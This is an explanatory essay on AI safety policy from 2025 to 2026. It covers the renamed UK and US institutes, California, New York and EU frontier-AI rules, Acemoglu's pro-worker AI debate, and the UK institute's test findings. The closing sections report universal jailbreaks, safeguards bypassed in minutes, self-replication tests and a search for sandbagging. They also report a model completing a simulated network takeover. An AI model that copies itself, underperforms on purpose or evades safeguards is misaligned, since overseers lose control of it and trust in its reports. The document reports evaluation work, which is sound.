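Three days after the summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. On the same day as the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

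When the institute launched in 2023, ministers promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding document also proposed to study some of these social harms after models were released, through usage data and incident reports. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was therefore not quite right to say that its focus "from the start has been on security". But the institute's published tests had left social harms out, so Kyle dropped a promise more than a working program. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The challenge supports the development of remedies for discrimination, but it does not replace a team that tests frontier models for bias before release.

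The United States followed on June 3, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, the institute had worked from the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

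| Subject | Britain's institute from February 2025 | The American center from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Keeps | Keeps |
| Loss of control | Keeps | Not in the list of tasks |
| Manipulation of users | Keeps, as research on "human influence" | Only as influence by hostile states |
| Bias and discrimination | Drops | Not in the list of tasks |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Adds a dedicated team | Not in the list of tasks |
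| Rival countries' AI | Tests models from any source | Adds checks for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Trade and competition | No role | Tracks the AI race and opposes "burdensome" foreign rules |

The British and American institutes differ most clearly on loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The UK AI Security Institute still lists research on alignment, control of misaligned systems, and whether models can copy themselves or evade control. The word "demonstrable" in the American mandate works against this kind of research, because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

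The center also took on conflicting duties. It became industry's main point of contact in the government and had to defend American companies against foreign regulation while judging whether their models were dangerous. This gave it reasons to understate any dangers it found, though the statement does not show that it did.

The testing changed much less than the mandates. Both bodies kept their focus on hacking and biology and still relied on companies to volunteer their models. The House Science Committee (2026) described the American center in January as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. In summer 2026, before the administration sidelined it, the center tested GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of its release. The main addition was the study of foreign AI. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones that covered ability, security and the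 repetition of Chinese government narratives.

### The international network

The institutes' network also changed its name. At its launch in November 2024, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described their purpose as a "new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The United States remained a member, which might have been harder under the old name. All ten founding members, including Kenya and the European Union, were still listed as members in 2026.

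In July 2026 the network met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference, having completed its first joint guidance on testing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to:

- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- make results comparable, for example by matching the settings under which models produce their answers
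- draw out a model's best performance
- keep records and fix faults during the run.

Weaknesses in these areas had made the 2024 joint tests hard to interpret, so the guidance is useful, particularly for the private evaluators it is meant to help. But it covers only measurement. It does not set the shared thresholds for severe risks that governments agreed to develop at the 2024 Seoul summit, so it leaves open which results should stop a release.

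Members also published their own answers to open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and people around the model, in realistic conditions. Evaluators would need such tests to find discrimination by an employer's software, so this work could eventually help detect some of the harms that Britain's institute had set aside. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible, except about details that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. The French body advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it.

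### The American AI Action Plan

Trump's officials published their plan on July 23, 2025. Most of it is meant to speed up AI. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they told agencies to identify and repeal rules that hinder AI, to review the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against AI companies, and to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome AI laws. They proposed faster environmental permits and federal land for data centers, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. They also wanted a "try-first" culture, and supported open-weight models partly because they might become global standards.

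The officials also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. They wanted new purchasing guidelines under which the government would contract only with language-model developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias".

The officials retained substantial testing. CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They reasoned that adversaries would probably soon have any dangerous capabilities found in American models. Agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers, and the Pentagon's research agency would work with CAISI on understanding and controlling AI systems, which partly restores a subject missing from Lutnick's list. The plan is strictest about biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would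 have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and the officials wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's section on national security testing. But the plan set no consequences for a developer based on its test results, and it left the decision whether and how to release an open model "fundamentally up to the developer". A company could still publish a model's weights after learning from CAISI that the model gives dangerous help with pathogens.

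They also argued for keeping standards on grounds that even a committed accelerationist could accept. They wrote that hospitals and other large organizations were slow to adopt AI partly because these organizations distrusted it and lacked clear standards for managing its risks. If that is right, some testing speeds up adoption.

### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

Binding rules on frontier developers came from elsewhere, including US states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews called the threat to states' funding another attempt to block these laws. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

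California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk in terms close to the 2023 list. The definition covers a model that could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert help with weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

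| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers using over 10^26 training operations; most duties need over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a risk framework; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a risk framework | Assess weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation; report to the EU AI Office; proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
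| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| State in late 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

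The state laws make the companies' voluntary frameworks enforceable. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine. But the company still writes the framework, and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Neither law lets officials block a release. New York's legislature had passed a version that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Newsom had vetoed a California bill with a similar prohibition in 2024.

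The European rules come closest to a full safety-first policy. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to stop if it finds the risks unacceptable, and under the AI Act the European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, though both must still meet the Act's requirements. But developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, so the rule depends heavily on whether the AI Office has the staff and the willingness to challenge those levels.

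### Was safety policy defeated, or did it shrink to national security?

Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming of the American institute as a shift in governance from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The January 2025 order, Vance's speech and most of the Action Plan support his view. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. The tasks in Lutnick's statement and the plan's testing section support this view.

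Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the policy. The US and British governments continued to identify weapons and hacking risks and test for them. Neither had ever made a model's release depend on the results. Biden's order required companies to report their tests but not to pass them, and Britain's government had promised a law on the most capable models but did not introduce one in 2025. Trump ended the reporting requirement, which was a real loss because officials again depended on what companies chose to show them.

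The evidence therefore favors the view that the safety-first approach shrank, with two qualifications. In the United States, it shrank further than the label "national security" suggests, because loss of control almost disappeared from the institute's mandate, even though an AI system that escaped its operators would plainly be a security problem. Meanwhile, binding rules expanded in California, New York and the EU, where lawmakers kept loss of control among the risks covered.

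Some critics of the change would also have objected to the old institutes. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from a research group that studies the power of technology companies, criticized the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defense, where the models' security flaws could create new dangers. Kyle said the laboratory would help assess what advanced AI can do in science. If he is right, the partnership gives the testers expertise they need. But an institute that works closely with the military may find it harder to report that a model is too unreliable for soldiers to use.

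## The criticism that safety policy does not choose what AI is used for

By the end of 2025, British and American officials were testing whether AI models could help people hack or develop weapons, while urging others to adopt AI quickly. Neither policy required them to say which uses of AI were worth adopting, and supporters of steering AI toward particular uses object to that omission.

Officials who test a model for danger can approve it, perhaps with conditions, or reject it. Once a model is approved, companies decide by default which uses get investment, training data and public contracts. A hospital chain can buy a system that helps its nurses diagnose more illnesses, or one built on the same model that lets it employ fewer nurses. The same approval covers both uses, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and junior programmers.

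This criticism differs from the accelerationists' complaint about delay. If the Commerce Department had cleared Sol on the day OpenAI announced it, that would have answered most of the accelerationists' objections but not the objection from supporters of steering. Accelerationists also leave the choice of uses to companies, but deliberately, because they expect competition to find better uses than officials would. The criticism therefore also depends on the claim that companies left to themselves will choose badly, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

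### Who controls the AI

In his 2024 essay on the safety debate, Acemoglu accepted that any technology should be as safe as possible. But he thought it matters most who controls a technology, what they want and what rules they must follow. Safety research on cars would not have stopped the man who used one as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.

He then gives a thought experiment. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can outperform all humans in most cognitive tasks, arrives in 2040, and that AI systems do not act on their own before then. In 2039 the systems are already extremely capable, and the people who control them, "Corporation X", can use them for any purpose, including an attack on democracy. Safeguards against malicious users do not bind the owner. The threat that people expect from AGI would therefore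 arrive before AGI, even if researchers had solved alignment.

Acemoglu argues that Corporation X could do harm without bad intentions, by enriching its shareholders until inequality was so great that democracy stopped working properly. He doubts that a rival Corporation Y would hold it back, since competition might make both more ruthless. He wants stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and more civic action to keep governments that control AI accountable.

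The argument exposes an omission. The institutes' published tests in 2024 covered what an outsider could do with a model, or what the model could do by itself, but not what the developer might do with it. A developer can use its own model without releasing it.

The criticism is a much weaker reason to worry less about loss of control. In an earlier article, Acemoglu told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the fact that climate change is already making hurricanes worse is no reason to ignore the famines it might cause later. Acemoglu has since partly changed his position. In a Twitter debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the economist Joshua Gans quotes him as calling it "obvious" that current models do things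 that conflict with human objectives. But Acemoglu still asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?", because the interests of AI company leaders differ from those of American workers.

### Automating a task or creating a new one

Acemoglu's 2024 essay does not discuss jobs, the subject of most of his other work on AI. His fullest statement on jobs is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, written with Autor and Johnson (2026). They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

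Expertise earns good pay when it is both necessary and scarce. American air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both jobs involve preventing collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training. A technology that lets anyone do what only certain workers could do before can therefore lower those workers' pay even if it raises productivity. The three economists sort technologies into five kinds by their effect on the value of expertise.

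| What the technology does | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Unclear, because higher output may lower prices |
| Makes machines better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
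| Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for the newcomers, may fall for the experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises |

They call only the last kind unambiguously pro-worker. They illustrate the three kinds with imagined AI tools for aircraft repair. The "Automator" gives step-by-step orders through a headset, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repair. Mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them. The "Assistant" helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, though it also lets novices compete with veterans. "Liftoff" trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new line of work with almost no existing workers to displace. An aviation regulator could find all three tools equally safe.

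Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself, because expanding what workers can do makes expertise less scarce and so lowers its price. He points out that teaching everyone to read ended the wage premium for literacy, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. He is right that a tool can fail this test only because it threatens people who are already well paid, so a government that applied the test literally would protect doctors from competition with nurses.

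The distinction between automation and new tasks is better supported. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, new skilled jobs appeared in factories and offices while machines were taking over old ones there. After that, most of the displaced work was still in factory and clerical jobs, but much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which often require a degree. Labor's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

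Automation's effect on the whole economy is harder to establish. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that labor's share of American income had fallen only from 62% to 60% after adjusting for pay in company stock. He also cited a French study that found no harm from automation. Acemoglu replied that the evidence is clear for individual firms and industries but "more complicated" for whole economies. He does not oppose automation, which he thinks supports prosperity if enough new tasks come with it.

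Acemoglu's hopes for AI depend partly on its limits. He and his co-authors argue that a tool that automates work must be almost flawless, while one that advises people can be useful without being right every time, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. This argument weakens as models become more reliable. A model that advises a mechanic this year may diagnose the fault alone next year, and it may learn any new task as quickly as the mechanic does. Acemoglu and his co-authors call AGI "distant", but in July 2026 he told Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected, though useful applications had spread slowly.

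### Why companies might choose too much automation

If pro-worker tools make people more productive, profit-seeking companies should want to buy them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why they might not.

Bargaining power is one reason firms may prefer tools that automate work to tools that extend workers' skills. Workers who are hard to replace can earn more than they would elsewhere, so managers gain by making them easier to replace. In an invented example, a factory using an automating tool produces goods worth 100, pays 40 in wages and keeps 60. With a tool that extends its workers' skills, it would produce 110, pay 60 and keep 50. The owners prefer the automating tool although it produces less. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at the tasks where workers earn such a premium.

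Habit and ideology may also matter. The largest AI companies have built their businesses on selling automation software, and startups that hope to sell to those companies copy them. Many researchers treat AGI as the field's highest goal, which makes a tool for electricians look like a distraction.

Acemoglu added a simpler reason in an essay that ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) summarizes. Businesses plan for automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and technology companies build it because they expect businesses to want nothing else. This is probably the best argument for a push from outside, because it holds even if no one is greedy or foolish.

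Nobody knows how much this matters. Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI investment goes into automation, and rely on anecdotes. Gans objects that they never identify what the market fails to price, whereas economists showed that the price of fossil fuels left out the cost of pollution. His objection is too harsh on the bargaining argument, which describes companies choosing a less productive tool. But a few such cases would not prove that the whole industry is heading the wrong way.

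Gans also doubts that companies adopt AI carelessly. Acemoglu and Johnson warned in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* about "so-so automation", such as self-checkout kiosks that replace cashiers without serving customers any better. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans replies that reorganizing a business around AI is so much trouble that companies do it only where the gains are large. Some companies surely fit each description, but neither side has counted how many.

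### What Acemoglu wants governments to do

Acemoglu does not want a second licensing system. When Cowen asked whether a regulator would inspect how each company uses AI and approve the pro-worker uses, he answered "Absolutely not". He thinks the change has to start with the ambitions of technology companies, and public policy has "a supporting role".

In *AI's biggest secret* (Prospect, 2025), he argued that developers should build tools that serve people instead of pursuing AGI, expand what workers can do instead of automating their tasks, and prefer specialized models to huge general ones. He also wants countries to cooperate instead of racing. He thinks these choices are linked, since anyone who expects AGI soon will see little point in training workers or sharing research with China.

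The policies he and his co-authors propose mostly work through money:

- Public buyers could set goals for AI in health care and education and buy tools that meet them. American government insurance programs pay 43% of the country's health spending, and taxpayers fund 92% of spending on schools.
- Research grants could pay for work on how people and AI make decisions together. Some combinations do better than either alone and others do worse. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024.
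- Prize competitions could reward the best designs, so that officials would not have to pick a supplier in advance.
- Congress could tax hiring and training workers at the same rate as buying equipment and software. The present tax code favors the software.
- Courts and lawmakers could stop companies from training AI on their employees' expertise without the employees' consent or any payment.
- Antitrust officials could restrain the dominant companies, and unions could have more say over the AI that employers use.
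- States could loosen occupational licensing, so that a nurse with a good AI tool may do some of a doctor's work.

In Prospect he adds a tax on digital advertising, to make collecting people's data less profitable.

Gans calls the proposals a "laundry list" with no clear link to any bias in the market. From the left, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) calls them "all too vague", although it defends Acemoglu against The Economist. Both criticisms are fair for some of the proposals. Breaking up a dominant AI company might only create several smaller companies that sell automation. Looser licensing would help nurses at doctors' expense, so it fails the proposals' own strict test of what is pro-worker. The tax proposal does have a clear link, because it would remove a bias that Congress created. So does public purchasing, because an order from a large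 buyer would break the deadlock in which everyone expects everyone else to want automation.

### Chen on the word "safe"

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, had a different explanation for why governments neglect such questions. On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris had promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including harm to individuals and communities. Many advocates for workers and civil rights applauded. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) warned that these advocates might have accepted a bad bargain.

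He argued that once an issue becomes a question of safety, governments respond with audits, standards and reporting requirements, and stop asking why companies may collect so much data or why workers have so little power to refuse. Suppose an employer installs software that tracks every worker's keystrokes. Auditors can check that it is accurate and treats men and women alike, and then certify it, but the audit gives workers no way to object to the tracking itself.

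Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising everyone a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made police violence seem legitimate as long as it was lawful. Reformers ended up improving police procedure while the prison population grew.

A single analogy cannot establish that "safe AI" will have the same effect, and Chen says only that it may. Biden's executive order, which he was responding to, is mixed evidence. It opposed undue surveillance of workers, but its reporting requirement for AI developers applied to the most powerful models. Chen also agrees that AI should be safe. His argument is a good reason to ask what a system's critics objected to when officials announce that it has passed safety testing.

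### A worked example of release, safeguards and use

Some simple arithmetic separates the question of danger from the question of use. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth 100, with a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 2,000. The expected cost of the disaster is 20, so release is worth 80. Safeguards that cost 10 would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2% and its expected cost to 4, so release with safeguards is worth 86. Holding the model back is worth 0. If the disaster would instead cost 20,000, release would be worth −100 without the safeguards and 50 with them.

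| Decision | If the disaster costs 2,000 | If the disaster costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 |
| Release it without safeguards | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Release it with safeguards that work | 100 − 10 − 4 = 86 | 100 − 10 − 40 = 50 |
| Release it with safeguards that fail | 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 | 100 − 10 − 200 = −110 |

If the disaster would cost 2,000, officials should allow the release whether or not the safeguards work. If it would cost 20,000, the right decision depends on whether the safeguards work, so testing them is very valuable. Officials should then allow the release only if they are at least 69% sure that the safeguards work, because below that level the risk of losing 110 outweighs the chance of gaining 50.

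The benefit of 100 is an assumption throughout. Suppose that spending 10 to adapt the model for a use that companies would otherwise neglect, such as helping rural nurses spot rare diseases, would bring another 40 in benefits. With the smaller disaster, this net gain of 30 raises the value of a guarded release to 116, and it is five times what the safeguards added. Even a perfect test for danger would not reveal this option.

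The nursing project also affects the decision about release. With the larger disaster, adding the project makes a guarded release worth 80 if the safeguards work and minus 80 if they fail, so officials need to be only 50% sure the safeguards will work. An official who is 60% sure should release the model with the project but hold it back without it. But no use in this example makes up for safeguards that are known to fail.

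The arithmetic treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a smaller but certain loss, which many people would reject if the huge loss were irreversible. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. If the 100 consisted of a gain of 150 for shareholders and customers and a loss of 50 for workers, the total would be the same, but the distribution would matter to Acemoglu.

### Can anyone predict which uses will help?

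The example also assumes that somebody knows the nursing project will bring 40. The economist Noah Smith doubts that anyone could. His 2023 Noahpinion article *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* asks readers to imagine themselves in 1870 with a list of the coming inventions, including cars, electricity, telephones and mass production, and to predict which would destroy jobs and which would create them. Anyone could have foreseen that cars would put people who looked after horses out of work, but nobody could have known how many people would work in car factories, or at what pay. Taken together, the inventions turned out well for workers, but even with a century of data economists would struggle to isolate the effect of each one.

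Experts on AI have done no better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Six years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Smith concludes that a panel set up to encourage helpful kinds of AI would hand out rewards more or less at random. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs.

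Forecasts have not converged since. A London School of Economics review of 74 studies, described in Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*, found estimates of AI's effect on employment ranging from minus 20% to plus 25%. In Acemoglu's worst case, in which policymakers and businesses do nothing, American unemployment could triple within ten years, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* gives his central estimate that AI will change about 5% of jobs in a decade and add around 1.5% to GDP. He calls that estimate "no more than a guesstimate". The two figures are compatible, but neither is enough to choose between two AI products.

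Smith's objection is a nearly decisive argument against any attempt to rank technologies by their effect on jobs over fifty years, but paying for a particular tool takes much less foresight. In the worked example, the backer spends 10 for a chance of gaining 40, so the project is worth trying if it has more than a 25% chance of success. If Smith is right that panels choose at random, the projects they pick could well have a lower chance than that. The chances would be better if the backer started from a problem people already had and measured the results.

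Acemoglu and his co-authors give an example from China, where food couriers usually have to phone customers to get into their buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that turned their typing into speech and customers' speech into text, and the gap in reviews closed. The developers could do this without a theory of the labor market because they knew what the obstacle was and could check whether they had removed it.

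The energy technology company Schneider Electric says an AI assistant halved the time its engineers spent on maintenance reports, but nobody has data on what happened to their wages. Smith points out a similar gap in early experiments with generative AI, which showed that it made workers better at their jobs but not whether employers would then hire more or fewer of them.

The same tool can also serve opposite purposes. A startup and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest built an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. Acemoglu and his co-authors guess that the two differ little as technology, and say they do not know whether employers will eventually use the assistant the way Amazon uses its app. This strengthens the case that uses matter, but it means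 that funding the right software is not enough if the employer can later change how it is used.

Smith would rather strengthen the people affected, which does not require a forecast. He points to Rotterdam, where dockworkers' unions reluctantly accepted automated port equipment after arrangements to keep their members in work, and to Germany, where unions have seats on company boards and tend to support automation. He also proposes cash benefits that governments could raise quickly, and a corporate tax that rises automatically when labor's share of income falls too low.

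Acemoglu also wants much of what Smith proposes. His latest book calls for a stronger safety net and more redistribution (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). Smith's plan also involves some steering by people who know the work, since a union with a seat on the board influences which uses of AI a company adopts. The plan's weakness is that unions represent their own members. Few private-sector workers in the United States belong to one, and a dockworkers' union has little reason to care whether cheaper shipping would help everyone else.

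### Should the testers choose?

Some people would accept the need to choose what AI is used for but not want AI safety institutes to make the choice. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice break into a network, but they have no special knowledge of how many nurses a country should have. Officials who both tested models and chose their uses might also go easy on a model that their favorite project relied on. The American center has had a similar conflict of duties since 2025.

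Britain already separates the two decisions for medicines. One agency decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and another body advises whether the National Health Service should pay for it. On this view, an institute that ignores the uses of AI is doing its own job.

Safety policy cannot be fully separated from value judgments. Before the Bletchley summit, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and her colleague Ewa Luger asked in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* which technical expert could judge whether a harm is "significant", or whose values a model should match. Car engineers once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died at much higher rates as a result. The engineers had chosen whom to protect without realizing it. In the worked example, testers can estimate that the chance of disaster is 0.2%, but they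 cannot test whether the disaster should count as 2,000 or 20,000, and the release decision depends on which number is used.

Testers should therefore report abilities and probabilities, while people who answer to voters decide how much danger is too much and which uses deserve support. Acemoglu argues in his debate with Gans that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". He rejects the reply that AI is too complicated for ordinary citizens to have a useful opinion on what they want from it.

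Gans worries that decisions from the top will stop people from experimenting. Acemoglu has suggested confining AI systems to safe areas of use, much as laboratories contain dangerous pathogens. Gans answers that if governments had done this from the start, most people would never have come across AI, and that society can learn to manage faulty AI as it manages faulty people. This is a good objection to restricting uses in general, but it does not apply to paying for additional uses, which leaves everyone else free to experiment.

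Separating safety work from decisions about what AI is used for justifies the institutes' narrow role, but it does not justify a government having only an institute. Britain can let its drug regulator ignore value for money because another body assesses it.

### Safety as a condition of benefit

Supporters of the safety-first approach can also reply that no use is worth much if the model behind it is dangerous. In the worked example, a release with failed safeguards loses 80 when the disaster is large, even with the nursing project. Smaller failures also ruin good uses. Acemoglu and his co-authors use the pulse oximeter as an example of a tool that lets less expert workers do more. But Vallor and Luger point out that during the COVID pandemic it often missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients. Ordinary medical testing on a wider range of patients could have caught this.

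A product can pass every safety test and still be one that a society would rather not have. Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-center contractors, has used AI to watch employees in Colombia through cameras in their homes. The software marks them as "idle" if they stop typing for too long, and sends managers screenshots when it detects someone eating or looking at a phone. It gives no help with weapons or hacking, so it would pass an evaluation for those dangers.

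The criticism is therefore a good objection to a government that only tests AI, but not to testing itself. Its weakest part is the claim that companies across the whole economy are choosing the wrong kinds of AI. The theory behind this claim is plausible, but there is little measurement to support it. That is a poor basis for an agency that tells private companies what to build, and Acemoglu does not want such an agency.

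The criticism is strongest where the government is already the customer. A government that pays 43% of health spending and 92% of school spending is a large part of the market, so it cannot leave the choice of uses to the market. Officials who pay for an AI system that replaces a teacher's time rather than one that supports it have chosen a use, even if they didn't mean to. Public money can also spread a technology quickly. After a 2009 law offered American hospitals incentives to use electronic health records, the share that had them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Those figures don't show whether doctors or patients were better off, so officials would need to measure that too and stop paying for tools that fail. Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that the American political system could tolerate many public failures, which may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty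 of prediction.

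## 2026: what the institutes' tests found

Supporters of steering have few measurements of which AI uses companies neglect. The British institute, AISI, had many more measurements of danger because it had run similar tests on successive generations of models. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models.

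### The position in December 2025

The best models completed half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. During 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete a hacking task that normally requires ten years' experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Models still struggled to string many such tasks together.

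The biology tests had improved since 2024, when multiple-choice scores were the only official public evidence. On open-ended questions about designing experiments, the best models now beat people with relevant PhDs by up to 60%. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those with only the internet. A workable plan does not show that a novice could carry out the procedure. AISI said novices with a model had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but gave few details.

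Red-teamers found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request) in every system they tested. Experts needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in one of two models released six months apart, and more than seven hours in the other. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort the developer had made, which is encouraging because companies can decide to make more effort. But AISI did not name the models, so neither customers nor members of parliament could tell which company's safeguards had failed in ten minutes.

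The institute also tested simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and AISI thought they would probably fail in real conditions. Staff searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) and found none. However, models can sandbag when told to, and the search could have missed a model that did not write down its intentions.

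### Attacks on a whole network

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one hacking skill at a time. To see whether a model can combine skills, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network on which an AI agent must carry out a long attack without help. The range called "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

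No model had finished the range before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

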